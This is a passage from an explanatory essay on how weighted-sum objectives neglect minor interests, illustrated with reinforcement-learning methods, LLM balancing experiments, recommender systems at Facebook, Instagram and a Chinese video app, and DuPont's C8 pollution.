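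Max-min can also accept large losses on other objectives for a small gain on the lowest-scoring one. Suppose a third interest scores 0.1 under each of the existing policies, and a new policy raises it to 0.2 while lowering the main and minor scores to 1 each. The agent would adopt the new policy, giving up 8 points on one objective and 5 on another to gain 0.1 on the third. Williams notes that max-min may be too conservative for this sort of reason, and tests softer versions, such as one that gives low scores extra influence without ignoring the rest.

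In Williams's experiments, small language models trained with seven rules, including a weighted sum and max-min, wrote answers of about equal quality according to GPT-4 Turbo. This is weak evidence about neglect, since the comparison measured overall answer quality, not how well the answers followed the worst-served principle.

If a strict priority order puts the main objective first, the minor one has no effect on the choice here, because no options tie on the main objective. If the minor objective comes first, the agent picks C and the main score falls to 5. The agent would also accept a main score of 1 to raise the minor score from 9 to 9.01. A strict order puts any gain in the top objective, however small, ahead of everything else, so it is risky when that objective can always be raised a little more.

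### Minimum thresholds

A threshold limits how much priority an interest has. The agent first ensures that the minor objective reaches a minimum, then does the best it can for the main one. With a minimum of 2 the agent picks D, with a minimum of 5 it picks B, and with a minimum of 7 it picks C. The minor objective's weight is irrelevant, and better alternatives for the main objective don't weaken the protection. But the loss to the main objective can grow without limit. A minimum of 5 lowers the main score by 1 before the agent discovers E and by 11 afterwards.

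One way to build a threshold is to ignore any score above it. Nguyen capped the treasure score at 20, so the submarine gained nothing by going past the middle treasure to the one worth 100. With equal weights on treasure and time, the agent then chose the middle treasure, which no weights could make it do without the cap. But a cap alone makes things worse for an interest with a small weight, so it has to be combined with priority for that interest. If the minor objective's score is capped at 2 points, it scores nothing until its weight reaches about 0.23, up from 1/7, because satisfying it adds less to the total.

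Developers can combine the two by giving one reward only when another objective has reached its threshold. If the agent in the A to D example earned main points only when the minor score was at least 5, policies A and D would earn none, and the agent would pick B however small w was. Liu and colleagues did this to put correctness ahead of brevity, and gave the length reward only for correct answers. With their own training method, accuracy on the hard contest rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Lowering the weight on length also began to have a steady effect, which it hadn't before.

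Thresholds are hard to set. Nguyen had to check the range of scores the agent produced and then try several values, and in the car problem even the best thresholds didn't outperform a weighted sum. A minimum may also be impossible to meet. If the minor objective must reach 10, none of the policies qualifies, and the result depends on what the developer has specified for that case. If all failing policies are rejected equally, the agent has no reason to prefer C to A. Under a rule to get as close as possible to the minimum, the agent picks C and disregards the main objective.

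Chance creates a further difficulty, as the spacecraft example shows. Many algorithms choose one action at a time, so once the ship has reached the other planet, the agent applies the 88 percent requirement, which is meant for the whole trip, to the return leg alone. The fast route succeeds 90 percent of the time, so the agent chooses it. That uses up most of the permitted risk, leaving only the safe route for the outward leg. The resulting plan also succeeds 90 percent of the time, but takes 19.9 units of time instead of 14.5.

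### Constraints as moving weights

Developers often enforce a minimum with a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that changes during training. The agent maximizes

main score + λ × (minor score − minimum)

and the training procedure raises λ as long as the minor score is too low. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is algebraically a weighted sum with weights that adjust themselves. They analysed how six earlier methods compute their updates, and concluded that all six rely on weighted sums, including some that their designers had presented as constrained optimization or as ways of repairing conflicts between objectives.

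The moving weight still helps a minor interest. In the A to D example with a minimum of 5, λ rises until it reaches 1/6, where B overtakes A. The developer doesn't need to know that number in advance, and if the units change or policy E appears, λ keeps rising until the agent gives E up. But the minor objective's score jumps from 0 just below 1/6 to 6 just above it, so a procedure that lowers λ again whenever the score exceeds the minimum may swing back and forth. If no policy can meet the minimum, λ grows without limit and the main objective ends up with almost no influence.

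Ambadkar and colleagues also identify a problem with adding the rewards together too early in each training update. Reinforcement learning algorithms estimate how much better or worse each action is than expected. Suppose an action is 4 points better than expected for one objective and 4 points worse for another. With equal weights, the sum is zero, as if the action had affected neither. In their tests on simulated robots and other tasks, summing first removed 50 to 65 percent of the learning signal, and the objectives pulled the policy in opposite directions in roughly 30 to 55 percent of training steps. Their method limits the size of each objective's update separately before applying the weights, and it found better sets of policies than the earlier methods.

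This cancellation mostly affects objectives with similar weights. If the weights in the same example are 0.99 and 0.01, the sum is 3.92, so nearly all of the signal remains, and nearly all of it favours the heavily weighted objective. An agent that optimized a weighted sum better would find policy A more reliably when w is 0.1.

### Leaving the choice open

Developers can avoid fixing the weights in advance by learning many policies and letting a person choose. Someone who saw the scores of A and B side by side would notice that giving up 1 point on the main objective gains 6 on the minor one, which is hidden when the minor objective has a weight of 0.1. Drago and colleagues propose a similar approach to collecting human judgments, in which people can mark two behaviours as incomparable when each is better in some respect. Current practice often discards such answers. Learning many policies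 is hard to scale, however. Pareto Q-learning stores its estimates for every combination of situation and action, and Shah and Jeewa couldn't run it even on Four-Room.

A language model agent can also receive several scores as text, without weights, and decide how to balance them. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this with two older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in ten runs of 100 steps for each task. In one task, the model divided up to 10 units per step between two goals with diminishing returns, and lost points if the totals became unequal. Both models often started sensibly and then drifted into serving one goal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first goal from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. An even split would have earned about a third more from the two goals, before counting the penalty for imbalance.

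Telling the models to balance the goals helped but didn't prevent the failures. In another task, the models had to keep two independent quantities near a target, and GPT-4o mini once pushed one of them more than 10,000 units too high. Both models could do the basic task, since they mostly succeeded when they had only one quantity to regulate.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training on weighted sums may have taught the models to favour extreme solutions. They also suggest that the models may have copied their own recent actions, which would make a slight early imbalance persist. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and they report no overall failure rates. But the two goals had equal weight in these runs, so an agent can neglect an interest even when its instructions treat it as equal.

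## Recommender systems and the people who barely register in their metrics

Weighted sums also determine much of what people read and watch. A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees, usually by predicting how that user will react to each option. Its choices can harm people who have little or no influence on the ranking. The cause may be a small weight, poor measurement or the company's interest in revenue, which is often why a weight is small.

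### How a feed is ranked

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the system behind one of China's largest short-video apps, which has more than 400 million daily users. When someone opens the app, the system narrows billions of videos to several million candidates. For each one, it predicts what this user would do, such as how long they would watch and whether they would like or share the video. It ranks the candidates by a weighted sum of these predictions and sends the top 10 to 20 to the user's phone. The platform's business goals determine the weights. Its income comes from advertising, virtual gifts and sales commissions, all of which depend heavily on how much people use the app.

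Suppose a feed gives a post 1 point per expected minute of viewing, 5 points times the chance of a like, and 20 points times the chance of a share.

| | Expected minutes | Chance of a like | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking video | 1.0 | 10% | 1% | 1.70 |
| Rumour about a nearby village | 0.8 | 5% | 10% | 3.05 |

The rumour ranks first, and its score does not depend on what it does to the villagers. The platform could subtract a penalty for predicted harm to other people. If the system predicted a 10 percent chance of harm from the rumour and none from the video, the penalty's weight would have to exceed 13.5 to reverse their order. A smaller penalty would still change some rankings, because many of the millions of candidates have nearly equal scores.

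The feed's ranking formula assigns weights to reactions, so people influence the feed only through reactions the system can observe and predict. Users with unusual tastes are hard to predict. The service has few tools for detecting harmful posts in some users' languages. Heavy use harms some users, but the formula counts it as success. People without an account produce no reactions.

### Readers with minority tastes

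Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's tastes from the behaviour of people who seem similar. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, model what this does to a minority. They start with a table of how much each user likes each item. No platform can learn every entry, so the recommender works from a simplified version.

The simplification, a truncated singular value decomposition, breaks the table into separate patterns of taste and gives each a strength, called its singular value. The recommender keeps only the patterns whose strength is above an "exploration limit". A high limit represents a recommender that has little time or computation to learn what people like.

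Suppose 90 users like only a bestseller and 10 like only a niche book, and each rates their favourite 1 and the other book 0. (This example isn't from the paper.) In a table this simple, the strength of each pattern is the square root of the number of users who share it, about 9.5 for the bestseller and 3.2 for the niche book. With an exploration limit of 4, the recommender drops the niche pattern and then estimates that the 10 niche readers like neither book. The model breaks ties in favour of the more popular item, so these readers get the bestseller.

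The neglected readers can outnumber the others. If there were ten such groups of 10, each devoted to a different niche book, every group's pattern would still have a strength of only 3.2. The recommender would offer the bestseller to all 190 users, including the 100 who have no interest in it.

Fedorova and colleagues study whether other users can fix this. In the paper's survey of 100 people who use recommendation platforms, 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided doing so, to influence what others see. In the model, a group of majority users agrees to rate a niche item more highly than they really like it. If 20 of the 90 bestseller readers rate the niche book 0.8, the weaker pattern's strength rises to about 4.4. The recommender then learns both patterns, and all 100 users get the book they like. A rating of 0.5 raises the strength only to 3.7, which doesn't change the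 recommendations. A rating above 1 is too high, because the recommender would start offering the 20 volunteers the niche book instead of the bestseller.

The paper gives general conditions under which some rating in the middle works, and an algorithm for finding it. When the conditions hold, no user gets a worse recommendation, so majority users have a reason to take part if they care even slightly about the minority. Slight concern is enough here partly because the model measures welfare only by how much people like what they are shown, and leaves out the effort of rating books they don't want.

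Fedorova and colleagues also tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a book-review site, by training a small language model to suggest young-adult books from 2015 based on each reader's earlier choices. The model mostly suggested popular books to readers with niche tastes. They then trained three more models on altered data, in which 80 percent of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books also added niche books to their records. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed. But this was a simulation in which an enormous group of volunteers promoted only ten book-and-author pairs, and real campaigns would rarely be so large or well coordinated.

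Fedorova and colleagues consider a recommender whose objective is the sum of every user's enjoyment, weighted equally. It still neglects the minority because it hasn't learned what they like. In the two-book example, lowering the exploration limit below 3.2 would solve the problem without any volunteers, so a more capable recommender would treat the niche readers better.

Revenue can still influence how much a platform explores. Learning the tastes of ten people takes effort and improves few recommendations, so it may not be worth doing. A platform that maximizes engagement has a further reason to leave things as they are, because in the model it benefits from the volunteers' protest when their extra ratings count as engagement.

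### Small language markets

Platforms also decide how much to spend on finding harmful posts in each country. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents. TIME's *The 5 Most Important Revelations From the ‘Facebook Papers’* reports that 87 percent of the company's budget for time spent classifying misinformation went to the United States, while North America had about 10 percent of daily users. News India Times' *How Facebook neglected the rest of the world*, which reprints a *Washington Post* investigation, cites a 2020 summary that puts the American share at 84 percent. If Americans made up a tenth of users, the company spent 47 to 60 times as much per user in the United States as elsewhere. Both figures cover only work on misinformation.

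Facebook also sorted countries into tiers before elections. According to Platformer's *The tier list*, Brazil, India and the United States were in "tier zero" at the end of 2019 and had "war rooms" that monitored the network continuously. Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Italy were in tier one, with slightly fewer resources. Another 22 countries in tier two had no war rooms. Everywhere else, Facebook would review election material only if a content moderator escalated it.

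Facebook uses programs called classifiers to detect prohibited posts automatically. In 2020, it had no misinformation classifiers for Myanmar, Pakistan or Ethiopia, although it had put all three in its highest risk category. It also had no hate-speech classifiers for Ethiopia's two biggest local languages as the country approached civil war.

Facebook's spokesperson, Dani Lever, replied that the company had dedicated teams for countries at heightened risk of violence and native speakers reviewing posts in more than 70 languages. Miranda Sissons, its director of human rights policy, told Platformer that the allocation followed United Nations guidance for businesses, which considers how widespread and severe a harm is and whether the company can remedy it. Those criteria are reasonable, but they don't easily explain why countries in the highest risk category went without basic tools. Mizzima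 reported that in November 2021 Facebook's vice president, Nick Clegg, defended the company's record outside the West but acknowledged, "We need to do more."

Revenue explains only part of this pattern. The Logic reports that the United States and Canada brought in nearly half of Facebook's revenue in the second quarter of 2021, while almost three-quarters of daily users lived outside those two countries and Europe. If Facebook had spent in proportion to revenue, the United States would have received less than half of the misinformation budget, not 84 or 87 percent.

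Two other factors may explain some of the difference. First, a classifier, like the pumping station, is useless until it is finished. An internal note estimated that after Facebook made a country a priority, it typically took a year to build hate-speech classifiers and improve enforcement. A language with a tenth as many speakers presumably needs nearly as much work, so small languages get no classifier. Second, tools built for American English may also help English speakers elsewhere, in which case the budget split overstates the difference in protection.

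The other factor is public pressure. After a United Nations report connected Facebook to an alleged genocide against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar, the company began putting large resources into the country in 2018. A former employee told the *Post* that there was less incentive to work on lower-profile countries, so Facebook didn't use many of the same measures elsewhere.

Poor measurement made the neglect harder to notice. India was a top priority and Facebook's largest market, yet an internal study found that much inflammatory content there was never flagged because the company lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers. The company says it introduced hate-speech classifiers in Hindi in 2018 and in Bengali in 2020. Where no classifier exists, the count of detected hate speech may be low even if hate speech is common.

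Facebook also planned to close some user reports automatically, without resolving them, if few people had seen the post or the problem wasn't severe, according to a May 2019 note described by Platformer. The note's author argued that reviewers should look for worse violations, because 75 percent of hate-speech reports concerned posts that broke no rule. This may well have been a better use of reviewers' time overall, but the rule could close a report of a threat that only a few neighbours had read, even if those neighbours were the people most able to carry it out.

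Some of the people at risk had no Facebook account. More than 50 people, most of them Muslims, died in riots in Delhi in 2020. Activists had warned Facebook about communal violence, and they say that calls to attack Muslims stayed online after people flagged them. Facebook says it removed content that praised or supported the violence. The documents don't establish how much the posts contributed to the deaths. A victim who never used Facebook would have suffered as much as one who did, but would have generated no engagement or reports. A ranking formula built from users' reactions omits such a person, so predicting those reactions better wouldn't help.

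The 2020 split is dated, and users in the United States have not always stayed better protected than users elsewhere. In January 2025, Meta was preparing to end its US fact-checking programme while still relying on independent fact-checkers in the rest of the world.

### Instagram's break reminder

Teenagers are well represented in Instagram's metrics as users, but the metrics can count harmful use as success. If a 14-year-old stays up scrolling until 3 a.m., time spent on the app goes up.

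In August 2026, four states took Meta, which owns Instagram, to trial in Oakland, California, as part of a lawsuit by 29 states. They accused it of designing features that addict children. One witness was George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's wellbeing team. The team's tools included "Take a Break", introduced in 2021, which prompted users to pause after they had scrolled for a set time, but only if they had turned it on.

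Volichenko testified that about two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users adopted the tools for limiting excessive use (Stanciuc, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, 2026). His team found that fewer than 0.165 percent had turned on the reminder and then taken the break. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) cites a different internal document, in which use of the feature was 1.8 percent at one point. All of these figures are small, though they may measure different things, since someone can turn on a reminder and ignore it.

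The team proposed turning the reminder on by default. According to MLex (2026), team members thought a default for all teenagers was unrealistic, so they narrowed the proposal to users joining at age 13, but leadership still refused. Volichenko said people feared "large declines" in the core metrics, which track how long and how often people use the app. Several levels of managers would have had to explain the declines to their superiors. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Volichenko's summary of the reason: "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable."

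Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, defended the company, saying that "Most teens didn't want" the feature and that Instagram went ahead with it anyway (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). He had written in 2021 that more than 90 percent of teenagers who turned it on in early tests kept it on. He also testified that Instagram had introduced many other safety features and had made this one the default for teenagers in late 2024, though the states' lawyer pointed out that this was after they had sued.

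Low uptake is weak evidence about what teenagers wanted, because most people leave most settings alone. The 90 percent figure is also weak evidence, because it covers only those who had chosen the feature. Fortune (2026) reports that Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, compared the tool to an airbag that drivers have to switch on every time they get into a car. A trial that randomly assigned teenagers to have the reminder on or off by default would have shown much more, including whether it reduced use.

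The number of teenagers harmed by heavy use is also in dispute. The psychologist Jean Twenge testified for the states that the evidence as a whole shows a clear causal path from heavy social media use to poor mental health. During cross-examination, Meta's lawyer noted that in one of her own charts, boys who used no social media were unhappier than boys who used it for up to five hours a day. Twenge acknowledged that her conclusions were about social media in general and couldn't be tied to Instagram or Facebook specifically.

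If Volichenko's account is right, his team had measured uptake and reported it to its managers, so poor measurement doesn't explain the refusal. Leadership apparently gave the teenagers' interest too little weight to justify risking a fall in use, which advertising revenue depends on. Narrowing the proposal to 13-year-olds didn't change this, perhaps because it reduced the possible benefit along with the possible loss, so the same small weight would still lead to refusal.

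The managers' incentives were also lopsided. They would have had to explain a fall in core metrics, but Volichenko said his own manager told him not to worry about low uptake of the feature because the team existed partly to protect the company from lawsuits. By his account, teenagers' interests were nominally represented by a team and a feature, but the feature changed almost nothing for most of them. This is one former employee's testimony, however, and the jury never ruled on it.

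The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower’s power* describes a similar pattern in the 2021 documents, which show Facebook studying how proposed policy changes would affect engagement. Lever replied that the company had no incentive except to give "the maximum number of people" as positive an experience as possible. But a company could sincerely pursue that aim and still serve a small minority badly, because a change that slightly annoys most users to protect a few would lower the total.

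### The settlement with the states

The trial ended on August 26, 2026, when Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, as Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, recounts. It agreed to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years and to change its products. A settlement isn't a finding that the accusations were true. Meta denied them and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. A federal judge approved the agreement with 29 of the states the same day, Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports. (In a separate Los Angeles case earlier that year, Meta and Google were held liable for harm to one young woman, who won $6 million.)

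The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., which also needs a parent to lift it
- no push notifications overnight or during school hours, with some exceptions
- hidden counts of likes and reactions
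- the option of a feed that isn't personalized
- an independent auditor to check that Meta complies

The time limit and the night block work like the minimum thresholds used in multi-objective reinforcement learning. They apply no matter how much engagement Meta loses, so teenagers' sleep no longer has to outweigh the core metrics in each decision. The optional feed is a weaker protection. Jackson quotes Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, who calls it a missed opportunity because few users change their default settings. Privacy researcher Jennifer King notes that the terms leave infinite scroll in place.

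Some of the required changes may also do little good. TIME reports that when Facebook studied removing likes from Instagram in 2019, users interacted less with posts and ads, but the company didn't find the relief from social anxiety it had thought might follow. Béjar wants the company to be required to reduce harm, with somebody else measuring the reduction. The auditor may help, but Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute expects that the states will have to keep its reports confidential.

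In its announcement, Meta (2026) presents the deal as continuing its work to protect teenagers. It argues that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another", so TikTok and YouTube must adopt the same rules. It puts the full payment at about $18 billion, of which $5.3 billion depends on those two rivals adopting similar protections and making matching payments. If rivals join, Meta's daily limit drops to one hour per app.

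If teenagers do switch apps that readily, a company that acts alone loses revenue and protects few of them. Competition could then lead even a company that cared somewhat about teenagers to refuse a safer default. But Meta's argument doesn't show that the break reminder would have driven teenagers away, because a prompt they can dismiss is much milder than a block.

The $17 billion payment is large, but modest for Meta. Jackson puts it at about three months' profit. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) gives Meta's 2025 revenue as $201 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, the payment would be less than 1 percent of that revenue each year. Liability attaches a financial cost to harm, and whether that cost changes a company's decisions depends on how it compares with the profit from the conduct in question.

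### A sleep campaign that increased late-night use

A platform may try to help its users without changing how it ranks their feeds. The Chinese video app that Luo and colleagues studied tried this from April 29 to May 6, 2022. It asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10 percent of users, the ranking system added a small bonus to these videos' scores between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. The bonus stopped once a user had received one of the videos.

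Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18.5 percent of the first group received at least one reminder, against 2.3 percent of the second. During the campaign week, late-night use in the treated group was 14.75 percent higher and total use was 2.18 percent higher. Use stayed higher for weeks after the bonus ended.

Their explanation is that the campaign retrained the recommender. Before it, the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and rarely showed them any, so those users had few chances to correct the estimate. The reminders gave them a chance, many responded, and the system began showing them more such videos. Luo and colleagues call this "forced exploration".

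The effect continued after the campaign, when the bonus was no longer putting reminders into anyone's feed, which supports this explanation. Luo and colleagues also report that the mix of content in people's feeds changed, and that the effect varied with how much celebrity content users had received before. Random assignment makes it likely that the campaign caused the increase. Why it did so is less certain, because the platform kept some details confidential, including the size of the bonus.

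The app got better at measuring users' tastes, and late-night use went up. Better measurement helps readers of niche books, who want more of what they like, but a tired viewer may like celebrity videos and still need to sleep. The app's ranking formula rewarded viewing and had no evident term for sleep, so the recommender used the better information to keep people watching. The problem in this case was the missing weight on sleep, and revenue gave the platform a reason not to add one. A penalty on late-night viewing would probably have been more direct than a video asking people to go to bed.

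### Engagement rewards and divisive content

Some users influence a feed far more than others because they react more. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built an online platform to study this, described in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. Participants saw a ranked list of news articles from across the political spectrum, clicked on one, and could then "highlight" it, which stood for liking or sharing. Each action raised the article's popularity, which changed the ranking for later participants.

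In the strongest setting studied, an ordinary click adds 1 point to an article's popularity and a highlighted click adds 101. People with extreme views highlighted more often than moderates, so this rule gives them extra influence. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 readers hold extreme views and highlight half of what they click, while the other 90 highlight 5 percent. If each reader clicks once, the 10 contribute 510 points on average and the 90 contribute 540, so a tenth of the readers have almost half the influence.

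In an experiment with people, D'Ignazi and colleagues compared a neutral ranking with one that strongly rewarded highlights and gave left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers separate lists. The second ranking led people to choose more extreme articles and widened the gap between what left-wing and right-wing readers chose. When the most extreme readers highlighted an article, it rose in the list shown to milder readers on the same side. The experiment tested the two features together, and only the simulations varied them separately.

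The weights are a direct cause. A moderate who reads an article and moves on may value it as much as someone who shares it angrily, but counts for a hundredth as much. Measurement contributes too, because visible reactions are easier to record than the value a quiet reader gets. The experiment involved no revenue, so the effect doesn't require a profit motive, although revenue may explain why real platforms reward active engagement.

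D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people chose to read, not whether their opinions changed. The results on opinions are less alarming. In their review of earlier work, they describe large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, in which changes to the feed strongly affected what users saw and how much they engaged, but had limited short-term effects on their attitudes. Other research on Facebook found that users' own choices reduced their exposure to opposing views more than the ranking did.

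A more recent experiment did find an effect. Researchers used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds without the platform's help. Participants' hostility toward the other party increased when posts expressing partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes were moved up the feed, and decreased when they were moved down. The results may differ from those of the election experiments because this one targeted hostile posts specifically, while a general change to the ranking alters many kinds of content at once.

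Experiments that find no effect on users' attitudes don't rule out harm to the people divisive posts target. A change in ranking could leave the average user's opinions unchanged and still help a call to violence reach the few people willing to act on it. An experiment that surveys a sample of users is unlikely to detect this, especially if the victims don't use the service.

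## Corporations and harms spread thinly over many people

A company can also harm a great many people slightly. The total harm may be large, but no single victim has much reason to object, so the harm may hardly affect the company's decisions.

### A million people who lose $20 each

Suppose a factory owner can spend $5 million to prevent a leak that would otherwise cost a million people $20 each, or $20 million in total. Prevention is worthwhile overall. But if the owner expects only a 10 percent chance of having to compensate the victims, the expected liability is $2 million. An owner who cares only about profit then saves $3 million on average by letting the factory leak.

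This owner in effect gives the victims' losses a weight of 0.1, because each dollar of harm lowers expected profit by 10 cents. A more capable owner can lower that weight, for instance by hiring better lawyers or hiding the leak, whereas the planner's weights in the water example stayed the same as it became more capable.

The company is unlikely to pay, partly because each person loses so little. Few people would spend hundreds of dollars on a lawsuit to recover $20. In a class action, one legal team sues on behalf of everyone and keeps part of the award. But lawyers need to expect their share to cover the work, and proving what a leak did to a million people can take years.

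Victims who try political pressure face a similar problem, which the economist Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a $100,000 campaign would get the authorities to stop the leak. Stopping it is worth about $18 to each victim, after allowing for the small chance of compensation, so no victim would pay for the campaign alone. Ten cents from everyone would fund it. But one person's 10 cents would almost never decide whether the campaign goes ahead, and people who give nothing benefit just as much if it succeeds. The factory owner keeps the whole $3 million saving and can spend part of it on lobbying without needing anyone else to contribute. Olson argued that large groups usually organize only when someone compels members to contribute or offers them a private benefit for joining, as a trade union might.

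The table shows how the owner's decision changes with the number of victims and the way the law charges for harm. The 90 percent figure is an assumption about how likely victims with large losses are to sue and win.

| | Chance of paying | Payment | Expected payment | Does the owner prevent the leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million people lose $20 each | 10% | $20 million | $2 million | No |
| Ten people lose $2 million each | 90% | $20 million | $18 million | Yes |
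| A million victims, tenfold damages | 10% | $200 million | $20 million | Yes |
| The same, but the firm has only $40 million | 10% | $40 million | $4 million | No |
| A tax equal to the harm | 100% | $20 million | $20 million | Yes |

Tenfold damages make up for the low chance that a firm will have to pay, but a firm can't pay more than it has. Tenfold damages can also make concealment more attractive than prevention. If the owner could cut the chance of paying from 10 percent to 2 percent for less than $1 million, hiding the leak would cost less than preventing it.

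A tax raises the effective weight to 1, but the government has to know about the leak and what harm it does. Unlike a minimum guarantee, a tax lets the harm continue if prevention costs more than the tax. The victims still lose $20 each in that case, unless the government gives them the tax revenue.

Someone who loses $20 hasn't lost anything vital, but economists also put a price on small risks of death. At $3.6 million per life, a $20 loss is equivalent to about a 1 in 180,000 chance of dying. If a million people each faced that risk, five or six would die, and it might never be clear which deaths the leak had caused.

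### DuPont and C8

From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used the chemical PFOA, also called C8, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used internal documents that emerged in lawsuits to work out why the company didn't stop.

By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that C8 doesn't break down in nature and builds up in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the young of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven employees who had worked with C8 while pregnant, and two had eye and nostril defects. The company moved women out of the C8 unit but told neither the authorities nor the plant's neighbours.

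In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from the surrounding area and found C8 in it. That May, executives considered whether to stop using C8, keep using it but install an incinerator to reduce emissions, or continue as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping. The executives chose to continue as before, and the company later more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales estimated what was at stake, in 1984 values.

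| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profits from using C8 | $1.1 billion |
| Health costs to 70,000 nearby residents | $369 million |
| Legal sanctions DuPont later paid | about $100 million |
| Building and running an incinerator | $18.8 million |

The incinerator would have cost about a twentieth of the estimated harm to health, and that estimate leaves out environmental damage and everyone outside the six nearest water districts. The sanctions came to about $1.1 billion before adjusting for inflation, but DuPont paid most of that in 2005 and 2017, so Shapira and Zingales discounted it at 9.8 percent a year, the return on safe government debt in 1984. Even an executive who foresaw the exact size of the sanctions would have gained by polluting if the chance of having to pay them was below 19 percent.

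The true threshold may have been higher. The calculation assumes that an incinerator would have removed the entire liability, but by 1984 the plant had already been releasing C8 for 33 years.

Shapira and Zingales can't tell what probability the executives had in mind, but argue that it was probably below 19 percent. Regulators were detecting little at the time, and the large payments followed four unlikely events:

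- A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the victims' side.
- DuPont's staff had written candidly in emails without realizing that a court could obtain them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just started allowing people exposed to a hazard to claim the cost of medical monitoring.
- The victims' lawyers used settlement money to fund a health study of about 65,000 people.

If the four events were independent and each had an even chance of happening, the probability of all four would be about 6 percent. That figure covers only the route that actually led to the payments. Other routes might have led to them too, which weakens the argument.

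The documents also don't show that executives made this calculation. A memo about the 1984 meeting, which left out key details, recorded a consensus that C8 wasn't a health hazard at low levels of exposure. Insiders did call C8 the company's "number one legal issue", but the study dates this to the 1980s in one place and the early 1990s in another. The figures are therefore good evidence that polluting could be profitable, but weaker evidence that executives polluted for that reason.

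### Why nothing stopped it

Shapira and Zingales attribute the failure of lawsuits mainly to delay. If the sanctions had come ten years earlier, they would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the probability below which polluting was profitable would have fallen to 7.4 percent. DuPont's control over information prolonged the delay. A company lawyer held workshops on what not to write down about C8, and when scientists asked in 1991 for money to study its effects, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

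Regulation relied on the company to report on itself. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had helped shape, let companies keep using existing chemicals unless the regulator had evidence of substantial risk. DuPont held most of that evidence. The company had once set a community safety guideline of 1 part per billion. When measurements exceeded it, a team that DuPont and the state regulator had jointly appointed raised the guideline to 150 parts per billion. Officials also moved between the regulators and the company.

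Fear for their reputations didn't restrain the decision-makers much either. By 2003, when serious press coverage began, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no sign that the press had linked any of the other ten to the scandal. Residents who complained risked their standing in a town where DuPont was the largest employer.

The health costs average about $5,000 per resident, so these people had far more at stake than $20. They didn't act sooner because the illnesses were delayed, affected only some of them, and had no visible connection to the plant.

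DuPont treated its own workers much more cautiously than its neighbours. It set very low exposure limits for employees, and executives at the 1984 meeting heard assurances that exposure was below those limits. The memo contained no such assurance about the community. One plausible reason for the difference is that the company needed its workers and could easily connect their illnesses with their jobs.

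Some of the remedies Shapira and Zingales propose would make harm visible sooner. Whistleblowers could receive a share of the penalty, and the government could tax settlements that require secrecy. They also propose that courts add compound interest to damages, so that companies gain less from delay. For chemicals that never break down, they suggest requiring evidence of safety first, though they note that Europe's more cautious rules haven't yet solved the problem.

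### Payments up to 2026

Companies have since agreed to pay far more over PFAS, the "forever chemicals" that include C8. DuPont had moved its C8 business into a separate company, Chemours, which agreed to a $450 million settlement in June 2026 over PFAS releases (Justice Department, *Chemours Agrees to $450M Landmark Settlement Agreement for Releases of PFAS*). The deal includes a $22.5 million penalty and doesn't resolve DuPont's liability. In August a federal judge approved settlements in which DuPont and 3M will pay New Jersey up to $2.5 billion over 25 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

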